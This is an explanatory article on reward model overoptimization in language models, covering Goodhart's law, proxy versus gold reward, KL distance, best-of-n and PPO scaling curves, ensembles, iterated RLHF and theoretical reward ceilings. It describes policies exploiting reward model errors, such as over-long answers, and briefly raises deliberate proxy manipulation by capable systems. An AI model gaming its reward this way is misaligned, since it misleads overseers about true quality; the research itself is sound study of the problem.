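# Measuring the gap between proxy return and true return as optimization pressure grows

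## Proxy return, true return and optimization pressure

In machine learning, a proxy is a score that a system optimizes because its designers' real goal is too slow, too costly or too vague to measure directly. A good proxy tracks the real goal closely in ordinary conditions. Under hard optimization, however, the proxy score tends to keep rising while the real one rises more slowly, stalls or falls. Researchers have measured this divergence in language models that optimize predicted human preferences and in agents that plan with a learned simulator of their surroundings.

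The general idea, known as Goodhart's law, is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from this wording. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularized a reformulation by Keith Hoskin. Neither wording specifies how much pressure causes the failure, or whether the goal itself suffers or merely stops improving. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) says that attempts to formalize the adage mathematically began only in recent years.

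### Two ways to predict a return wrongly

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, supplies most of the vocabulary. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions: a commuter who takes the ring road unless it rains is following one. For a language model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it, the policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A *reward* scores a single step, and a *return* adds the rewards up. If the commuter counts the minutes saved each morning, the return is the total for the year. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected return of a policy π as

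J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, r is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), the *effective horizon*, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps.

A system can learn either of two inputs to this sum from data. A *reward model* predicts the score a person would give. A *learned dynamics model*, also called a world model, predicts what will follow an action, much as a navigation app uses past traffic to predict how long a route will take.

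Errors in a reward model and errors in a dynamics model can both inflate a predicted return. A diner may get exactly the meal that an app described and dislike it, because the app was wrong only about the score. A driver may sit in a jam that an app did not forecast, in which case the app was wrong about the journey, not about the value of arriving early. Similarly, a reward model scores a response that a language model has already written, so it can only be wrong about the response's quality. A planner with a learned dynamics model may have a perfect reward function and still fail, because the plan it rates highest depends on events that would not happen. Researchers call this *model exploitation* when the plan scores highly because of the model's errors.

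*Proxy return*, or predicted return, is the score that the learned stand-in gives a policy or plan in either setting. *True return* is the score that the same policy or plan gets from whatever a study treats as ground truth. This can be a human or automated judge, a set of correct answers, the real environment, or a *gold reward model*, which is a large fixed reward model that replaces the human judge in a synthetic experiment. The *gap* is proxy return minus true return, with both on the same scale.

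### A widening gap is not yet a downturn

Suppose that a policy's proxy return at four rising levels of optimization is 1, 2, 3 and 4. If its true return is 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the gap quadruples even though true return rises at every level. If its true return is instead 0.5, 1, 0.8 and 0.3, the second level is the *turning point*, and any optimization beyond it is *overoptimization*. The gap always widens when true return falls while the proxy rises, but a widening gap does not show that true return has fallen. In the first case, one should discount the return predicted by the proxy and keep optimizing, whereas in the second one should stop at the turning point.

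*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes a related distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless for the goal, and a strong one, under which it is harmful. The weak law describes a plateau, which is intermediate between the two sequences above.

In the simplest model of a proxy, the gap keeps widening as optimization pressure grows, but the expected true score never falls. Let the proxy score P be the true score V plus independent noise Z. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failure *regressional*. Selecting for a high P selects partly for a high V and partly for high noise. Suppose V and Z are both normal, with mean 0 and equal variance, and a candidate has a proxy score of 2. Because V and Z have the same distribution, each contributes half of that score on average, so the expected true score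 is 1 and the expected gap is 1. For a candidate with a proxy score of 4, both double to 2.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal truth and normal noise:

E[V | P = p] = E[V] + (p − E[V] − E[Z]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)).

When two variables are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Here the predictor is the proxy P, which is the true score V plus independent noise. The covariance of V and P is therefore Var(V), and the variance of P is Var(V) plus the variance of the noise. The slope is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true score. If the noise has three times the variance of V, the slope is 1/4, and a proxy score of 4 predicts a true score of 1.

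A slope below 1 makes the gap grow with p. A slope above 0 means that the true score never falls, however noisy the proxy, and the candidate with the highest proxy score still has the highest expected true score. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds if the noise is small and bounded instead of normal. So when they observed gold scores that rose and then fell, they could conclude that something other than these kinds of noise was the cause.

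How much depends on "well-behaved"? Quite a lot, it turns out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang kept the noise independent of the goal and varied the distributions. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential noise, the expected true score rises and then goes flat. With power-law noise, whose extreme values are far more common, it rises, drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection. The reason lies in the cheapest way to reach a very high sum. Normal distributions thin out so fast that a moderate amount of truth plus a moderate amount of luck is likelier than a huge amount of either. Under a power law, one freak value of the noise is likelier than the compromise. By the authors' rough rule, a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.9 may already mislead anyone who keeps less than the top 49% of candidates, and safely keeping the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.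 (When the goal has a power-law tail of its own, the trouble can start much later.)

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about selection above a threshold when the proxy score is the sum of the true score and an independent error. If the true score has no upper bound and the error has a sufficiently light tail, the expected true score grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true score, the expected true score returns to its average before selection. It cannot fall below that average, because selecting for a high sum never favours low true scores when the error is independent. A true return that falls below its starting level therefore suggests that the error depends on what is being scored.

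Such dependence is probably the normal case. Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post from which the paper grew, objected that proxies seldom err at random; they err in particular kinds of situation. The post's page also carries a neat counterexample. Let V be standard normal, add noise of variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and add none otherwise. This proxy is more accurate than a uniformly noisy one, since it measures the best candidates perfectly. But almost everything that clears a very high threshold is now a mediocre candidate with lucky noise, and the expected true score can no longer grow without limit. (The post puts its limit at 0. Working the integral through gives 1, which leaves the point intact.)

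### Inputs unlike the training data

Manheim and Garrabrant's *extremal* type of failure covers the situations those readers had in mind. Selection for an extreme proxy score moves the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. They describe two routes. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate only over the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relation itself may change at some boundary, as when wind exceeds what an instrument was built to measure and its readings become systematically too low. (Their taxonomy has two further types, causal and adversarial, which require someone to intervene in the system or to game the measure. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection.)

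Gao and colleagues give an example in which longer answers are always better in the training data. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which is accurate within that range of lengths. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps, but the reward model keeps raising their scores. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to account for most of the downturn in their experiments.

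A learned dynamics model has the same weakness. A navigation app with no records of a mountain track might wrongly predict a fast trip along it, and a search for the fastest route would then pick the track because of that error. Levine and colleagues identify the shift between a system's training data and the situations its new policy reaches as one of the central difficulties of learning from a fixed dataset.

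*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. This makes a turning point hard to forecast. Measurements at low optimization pressure can be used to estimate noise and correct for it, but not to detect an error confined to inputs that nobody has yet produced.

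### KL distance and best-of-n

To plot either score against optimization pressure, one needs a number for the pressure. The usual choice for language models is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL distance, of the optimized policy π from the policy π₀ it started from:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y to a prompt, and experimenters average the result over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The distance is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy favours responses that were once rare. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers a useful special case: if the new policy samples from the old one but keeps only responses in some subset, the KL distance is minus the logarithm of that subset's original probability. Keeping the top 1% costs log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Many results use the square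 root of the KL distance, written d, so that 10 nats corresponds to a d of about 3.2.

The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n* sampling: draw n responses from the starting policy, score each with the reward model, and keep the one with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described the procedure as a mildly optimized policy that needs no training, and gave its KL distance as

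KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL distance of best-of-n from the starting policy is log n − (n−1)/n. The log n term appears because best-of-n is roughly like picking from the top 1/n of responses. To derive the exact formula, we replace each response with its rank u, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Under the starting policy, u is uniform. The largest of n uniform draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL distance is the average of log n + (n−1) log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

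The table lists its values and the expected scores of the winning candidate in the earlier example, where truth and noise are independent normal variables with variance 1.

| n | KL distance (nats) | Expected proxy score | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Raising the optimization pressure of best-of-n from about 6 nats to 10 takes sixty times as many samples, which is why OpenAI regards the method as suitable only for small amounts of optimization and uses reinforcement learning for more. Gao and colleagues still ran it at n = 60,000 to test a curve they had chosen from data up to n = 1,000.

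The formula also depends on a condition that many users have left unstated. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the formula gives an upper bound, which is not always the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most produce the better output every time, at a KL distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. It is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, so that the same response rarely appears twice. Yes-or-no answers don't meet that condition, but long free-form answers may at moderate n.

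### Putting both scores on one scale

Subtracting the raw score of one reward model from that of another does not give a meaningful gap. A reward model learns to predict which of two responses a labeller preferred. That prediction depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the model just as accurate. The size of a unit can also vary between models. For both reasons, a proxy score of 7 and a gold score of 3 cannot be compared directly.

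Gao and colleagues normalized the scores after running their experiments. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, which makes all curves begin at the same point. They scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. Finally, they rescaled each proxy's scores so that the preference probabilities they implied best matched held-out labels recording the gold model's confidence.

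The size of the gap depends on the choice of scale. In the equal-variance example, halving every proxy score eliminates the expected gap, though no policy has changed. Multiplying scores by a positive constant or shifting them changes the height of a peak but not the turning point, which is the amount of optimization at which the peak occurs. Studies of learned dynamics models mostly avoid the scale problem when they apply one reward function to both predicted and real events, because the two returns then share a unit.

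For language models, the horizontal axis (optimization pressure) can be KL distance, its square root d, the number of samples n or the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues also consider the proxy score itself, because it is the quantity under direct optimization. For planners with a learned dynamics model, researchers can vary the planning depth (how many steps ahead the planner looks), the effective horizon, or the search budget (how many candidate plans or refinement steps the planner uses before it acts).

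## Reward models checked against a gold reward model

Human judgements are the obvious check on a reward model. In 2020, OpenAI researchers optimized several summarization policies to different degrees against one reward model, then asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that light optimization improved the summaries and further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. This result covers one reward model on one task. Fitting a formula for how quality changes with optimization requires accurate averages at many levels of optimization and for many reward models, which takes a great many labels because small differences in quality are hard to detect.

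Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a gold reward model both to label the training data and to score the results. Most later measurements of overoptimization in language models use the same design.

### The synthetic experiment

The gold model has 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. Gao and colleagues started from a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers written by people. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and whichever answer had the higher gold score counted as preferred. Of the 100,000 comparisons this produced, 90,000 served to train proxy reward models and 10,000 to test them. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so even the largest was half the size of the gold model. (Two smaller proxies did little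 better than chance, and the team left them out.)

The team then optimized against each proxy in two ways. For best-of-n, they drew a large batch of answers per prompt and used an estimator that averages over subsets of n answers, so one batch gave scores for every smaller n. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more likely in small, limited steps. In both cases, the optimizer used only the proxy's scores, and the gold model scored the results.

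One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 both selected an answer about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Scores on a single prompt change abruptly like this, and the regular curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

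### Two curves and their turning points

Let R be the average gold score, with the starting policy at 0, and let d be the square root of the KL distance. For best-of-n, the gold scores followed

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning they followed

R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β take different values for each method and each reward model.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. Putting that distance back into the formula gives a peak gold score of α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

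For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the turning point is d = exp(α/β − 1). At that distance the factor α − β log d equals β, so the peak gold score is β · exp(α/β − 1).

The table works through one example. Its coefficients are illustrative, not values that Gao and colleagues fitted.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative α and β | 1 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.15 |
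| Turning point in d | 2 | 7.4 |
| Turning point in KL distance | 4 nats | 55 nats |
| Peak gold score | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| KL distance at which the gold score is back to 0 | 16 nats | 403 nats |

The parabola is symmetric, so the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the turning distance. Few experiments could go that far, since best-of-n needs about 147 samples to reach 4 nats but about 24 million to reach 16. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the turning distance.

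The turning point for reinforcement learning is also more sensitive to the coefficients than the one for best-of-n, because it depends exponentially on α/β. If β is 10% lower than in the table, the turning point for best-of-n moves from 4 to 4.9 nats, but the one for reinforcement learning moves from 55 to 106 nats. A small error in a fitted β can therefore put the predicted stopping point for reinforcement learning off by a factor of two. This lowers the gold score only slightly, because the curve is flat near its top. With the coefficients in the table, stopping at 106 nats instead of 55 gives a gold score of 1.03 instead of 1.11.

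### How well the formulas predict

The best-of-n formula was chosen before the run up to n = 60,000, and its curve predicted the new gold scores well. The extension was more modest than the sample counts suggest, because the formula's variable, d, rose only from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000.

The reinforcement-learning formula has had a weaker test, because the team had the full runs available when they chose the form of the curve. They then fitted the curve to the low-KL part of each run and compared it with the rest.

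That formula also can't be right near d = 0, where its slope, the gain per unit of distance, grows without limit. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the resulting curve extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), also has a finite slope there but needs a third coefficient, and in the best fits γ was small. For small γ, d^γ is approximately 1 + γ log d, so the power law is approximately the logarithmic formula again. The logarithmic formula is best taken as a compact description of the range they measured.

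They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. Under best-of-n, the scores look almost straight when plotted against d, but they are slightly concave and a straight line did not fit them well. Refitting the gold score formulas to the proxy scores gave a much smaller β and predictions that were too low at high KL. With both methods, the proxy score eventually seems to grow roughly in proportion to d.

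Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score, including its turning point, and could measure the gap at any point they had sampled. But they had no reliable formula for how wide the gap would be under stronger optimization than they had sampled.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

With the policy and dataset held fixed, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. β fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so all the improvement came from the lower β. With α fixed, a lower β gives a later turning point and, if that point lies beyond d = 1, a higher peak. The team used these trends to predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes.

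More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed less regular trends. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which studies how much optimization a set of preference data can support, notes that the experiment yielded no explicit law for dataset size.

Reward models of every size did barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. To find out whether these models needed more training steps, the team varied the number of passes through the data and measured the loss on held-out comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

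| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The second and third rows have the same number of training steps, but only the third shows a clear improvement. The four passes over the smaller set did not raise the gold score at all, so the reward models lacked distinct comparisons. Larger reward models did not pass the threshold much earlier than small ones. This contradicts other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be an artefact of their setup.

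They also suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through model size or more data. If so, a test on held-out comparisons, which takes little compute, would predict robustness before anyone optimized a policy. The gold scores at n = 1,000 only weakly supported this idea.

Policy size had little effect on how far optimization could go before the gold score began to fall. A stronger policy could plausibly find a proxy's flaws sooner, so Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a policy of 6 billion parameters. It started with better gold scores and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance as that of the 1.2-billion-parameter policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Results were similar with a 12-million-parameter proxy and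 a 3-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of training mainly reweights responses the starting policy would already produce, so a larger policy would have a better starting point without putting more pressure on the reward model. They tested only two policy sizes, so they couldn't rule out a trend over a wider range.

### KL distance and the proxy score as measures of pressure

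Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, and its gold score peaked at a much greater KL distance. In the illustrative example, best-of-n reaches a gold score of 1.0 at 4 nats, while reinforcement learning reaches it at about 19 nats.

Best-of-n draws every answer from the starting policy, and the KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO updates the policy at each step, building on the previous update. Without a KL penalty, this distance grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps.

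Some of that movement may do nothing for either score. Suppose a policy chooses between two equally good synonyms at ten places in an answer, picking each with probability 1/2. If training makes it always pick the same one, each place adds log 2 to the KL distance, for a total of 6.9 nats. That is more than best-of-1,000 uses, and the answers are no better or worse. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance works well for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing methods. Using the exact KL of best-of-n would make the difference between methods larger, because Beirami and colleagues proved that the usual formula can only overstate it.

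The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger increase in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but it later peaks at a higher gold score. The drawback of using the proxy score as an axis is that its units vary between reward models.

### The KL penalty

Many systems subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to how far the policy has moved from the initial policy π₀. The penalty is usually a coefficient times log(π(y)/π₀(y)), whose average over the policy's answers is the KL distance. It discourages drift towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Ideally, it would also lead to better answers at a given KL distance.

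Gao and colleagues found no such benefit from the KL penalty. They varied the penalty with the policy and proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters, and the gold score depended only on the KL distance the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping training early. At a given KL distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs.

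The researchers warn that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings. PPO also indirectly slows the policy's drift by limiting how far each update can move it from a recent version. This limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

A later experiment with openly available models gives some reason for caution about the view that a penalty only stops training early. If that view is right, a well-chosen penalty strength should leave the policy near its peak gold score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) deliberately mislabelled 25% of their training comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and the final gold score suffered significantly. They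 then trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a term that grew with disagreement among the scores. With either method, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with no notable loss in gold score. This doesn't refute the early-stopping account, because a coefficient between the ones they tried might have done better for the single model.

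### What α and β may stand for

Since the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional failure, which slows the rise of the gold score without reversing it. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal failure. If so, the fall in β for larger proxies would mean that larger reward models are more robust to answers unlike their training data.

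Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect their policies to manipulate the proxy deliberately, because the models were too weak to do so. They warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has since provided direct evidence that the proxy errs more often on unfamiliar answers. Dai and colleagues collected the answers that policies wrote during PPO training and sorted them by whether they contained any token (a word or piece of a word) that had practically no chance of appearing at that point in the reward model's training data. They then paired each answer with one from the starting model and checked how often the proxy and a gold model preferred the same one. Over three runs, the two agreed on 72–76% of pairs when the policy's answer contained no such token and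 on 58–62% when it did, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The share of answers with unfamiliar tokens grew as training went on, as it must if the extremal account of the downturn is right.

The interpretation of the coefficients is easier to justify for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. In the parabola for best-of-n, α is the slope at d = 0, where the β term has no effect. In the logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning, α is the gold score at d = 1, because log 1 is 0. Below that distance log d is negative, so the supposedly harmful β term adds to the score. The split between the two terms also depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats moves part of the β term into α, although no policy has changed. For reinforcement learning, the two coefficients therefore describe the curve but do not cleanly separate two causes.

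### Fresh feedback in several rounds

If unfamiliar answers cause the downturn, collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers should postpone it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate by how much. Suppose that a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. A round covers a distance of d/k and contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k of these gives

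R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

so the gain over a single round of the same total distance is βd log k. The α term stays the same, which means that fresh labels do nothing about the regressional part.

This result assumes that the coefficients are the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their observation that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes d grow in proportion to the steps. They also note that k can't increase forever, because very short rounds fall in the region near zero where the formula fails.

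The assumptions are stronger than they look, because they imply that each round would add as much to the peak gold score as the first. Setting the slope of the new formula to zero gives a turning point of d = k · exp(α/β − 1), which is k times as far as before, and the peak gold score is also k times as high. Four rounds would therefore yield four times the gain of one.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and new simulated labels on 1,000 prompts each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds for most variants, and a small amount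 of overoptimization persisted in all of them.

Neither assumption fitted these runs well. The reward models became more robust from round to round, especially when each one trained on all the labels collected so far, so the coefficients can't have stayed constant. The best variant also returned the policy to its starting point before each round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula describes, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. These runs aren't an entirely fair test of the formula, since every round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps. A developer who stopped each round before the gold score started to fall might get better results.

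### Gold models and people

The most serious doubt about the design is that the gold model's scores may differ from a person's judgment. For the riddle above, best-of-30,000 selected an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge", so the pothole answer counts as an improvement in the experiment.

Shared errors are a particular worry because the gold model and the proxies all use the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. If both overrate long answers, for example, longer answers will raise both scores, and the error won't show up in the gap between them. Such errors would make the measured gap too small and the measured turning point too late.

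Gao and colleagues concede much of this. They say the results might not transfer to real settings, and they mention correlation between reward models as one possible reason. The main limitation they name is that their design leaves out another source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They defend the approach by pointing to the cost of human labels, and they report visually similar curves for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using a web browser. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the same caveat applies to any inference from the experiment to deployed systems.

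Later experiments reduce the worry about shared architecture. Coste and colleagues reproduced the results qualitatively with proxies and policies from the open Pythia family and a gold model from outside that family, which other researchers had trained on human preferences. They found overoptimization both with and without mislabelled comparisons. Dai and colleagues used a gold model based on Llama 3 and proxies built on three other models, including the much older GPT-2, and ordinary PPO again drove the gold score down while the proxy score rose. Both studies still used models as judges, and Dai and colleagues note that model judgements are more consistent than people's. Their attempt at a more realistic test also used GPT-4o in place of human judges.

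Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the closest check against human judgment since then in *AlpacaFarm*, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. They hired 16 crowdworkers to compare answers, trained reward models on these comparisons, and optimized with PPO, best-of-n and a third method that fine-tunes a policy on its own best-of-n answers. Crowdworkers then compared the results with answers from an OpenAI model. As the proxy score increased, the optimized models' win rate rose and later fell. The downturn therefore appears with human labels and human judges on general instructions, as it did in the earlier work on summaries. Neither group fitted the formulas of Gao and colleagues to its human data, so the parabola and the logarithmic curve have yet to be tested this way.

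Dubois and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4, given a single fixed prompt, as both labeller and judge. It agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another person did (65% against 66%), but the downturn disappeared. When they replaced this single annotator with 13 differently prompted simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, the downturn returned. They suspect that variability in human labels makes the reward model worse, so it fails sooner.

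Noise can't be the only cause, because the gold labels of Gao and colleagues contained none and the gold scores still fell. However, their proxies had at most 3 billion parameters, while the reward models in *AlpacaFarm* had 7 billion. The larger reward model and unusually consistent labels may have moved the turning point beyond the range that Dubois and colleagues tested. A developer who relied on the single GPT-4 judge would have concluded that best-of-1,024 was much better than PPO, but human judges preferred PPO.

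## Why true reward rises with the square root of KL, and what stops it

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas because they fitted the measurements, not because a theory predicted them. But both formulas begin with d, the square root of the KL distance, and there is a simple reason why reward should grow with d. Suppose rewards under the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Raising the average reward by δ requires at least δ²/(2σ²) nats of KL, and shifting the whole distribution upwards achieves this minimum. A KL distance of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). With σ = 1, the first 2 nats allow a gain of 2, but gaining another 2 takes 6 more nats.

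No policy can gain more reward at the same KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that a ceiling of this form holds whenever the reward under the starting policy has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning its extreme values are no more common than those of some normal distribution. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, note that the same square-root limit applies to the improvement in true reward. If gold scores are normal with a variance of 1, the ceiling is √2 · d, so α in the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues can't exceed about 1.41.

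A ceiling leaves open how much a particular policy gains. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact answer for the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty. If λ is the penalty coefficient, that policy π multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of π/π₀, averaging it under each policy and subtracting gives

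gain = λ · [ KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π) ].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which counts the distance in both directions.

The square-root ceiling applies to both the proxy reward and the true reward, so it doesn't explain why they diverge. Explaining the gap also requires considering how little a proxy can learn from a finite set of comparisons.

### How much reward the comparisons can support

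In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias derive a ceiling that depends on the preference data. They assume a large collection of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons, each recording which of two responses was preferred. Whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know the rewards or the future prompts.

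A base policy picks responses without information about their rewards, so its expected reward is μ. An informed policy has access to the comparisons, but its average KL distance from the base policy can be at most K. The gain is the informed policy's expected reward minus μ.

The limit from K follows from an entropy inequality, which holds for any distributions P and Q and any function f:

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[eᶠ].

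Let P describe what happens under the informed policy and Q what happens under the base policy, and let f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The left side is then t times the gain. On the right, the KL term is at most K, and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2 because rewards under the base policy are normal. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

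This is true for every t, so we can choose the one that makes the right side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K).

To find the limit from M, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The informed policy can therefore do no better than always to pick the best relevant response that appears in a comparison. Let Z be the amount by which that response's reward exceeds μ, or 0 if no such response beats μ. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, and on average at most 2pM relevant responses appear in the data, so

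E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, t · E[Z] is at most the logarithm of the left side. Dividing by t gives the same expression as before with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Together, the two limits are

gain ≤ σ√( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The table shows this ceiling for σ = 1 and p = 1%.

| Comparisons (M) | log(1 + 2pM) | Ceiling at K = 2 | Ceiling at K = 6 | Ceiling at K = 10 |
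|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

At 2 nats, the KL budget sets the ceiling in every row, so a hundred times more data makes no difference. With 3,000 comparisons, the data set the ceiling from 4.1 nats on, so going from 6 nats to 10 can't raise it.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget K near log(pM). They argue that a smaller budget leaves achievable reward unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. Nobody can measure p from a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing the first one. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can increase by about 2.3 nats (log 10), which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many samples.

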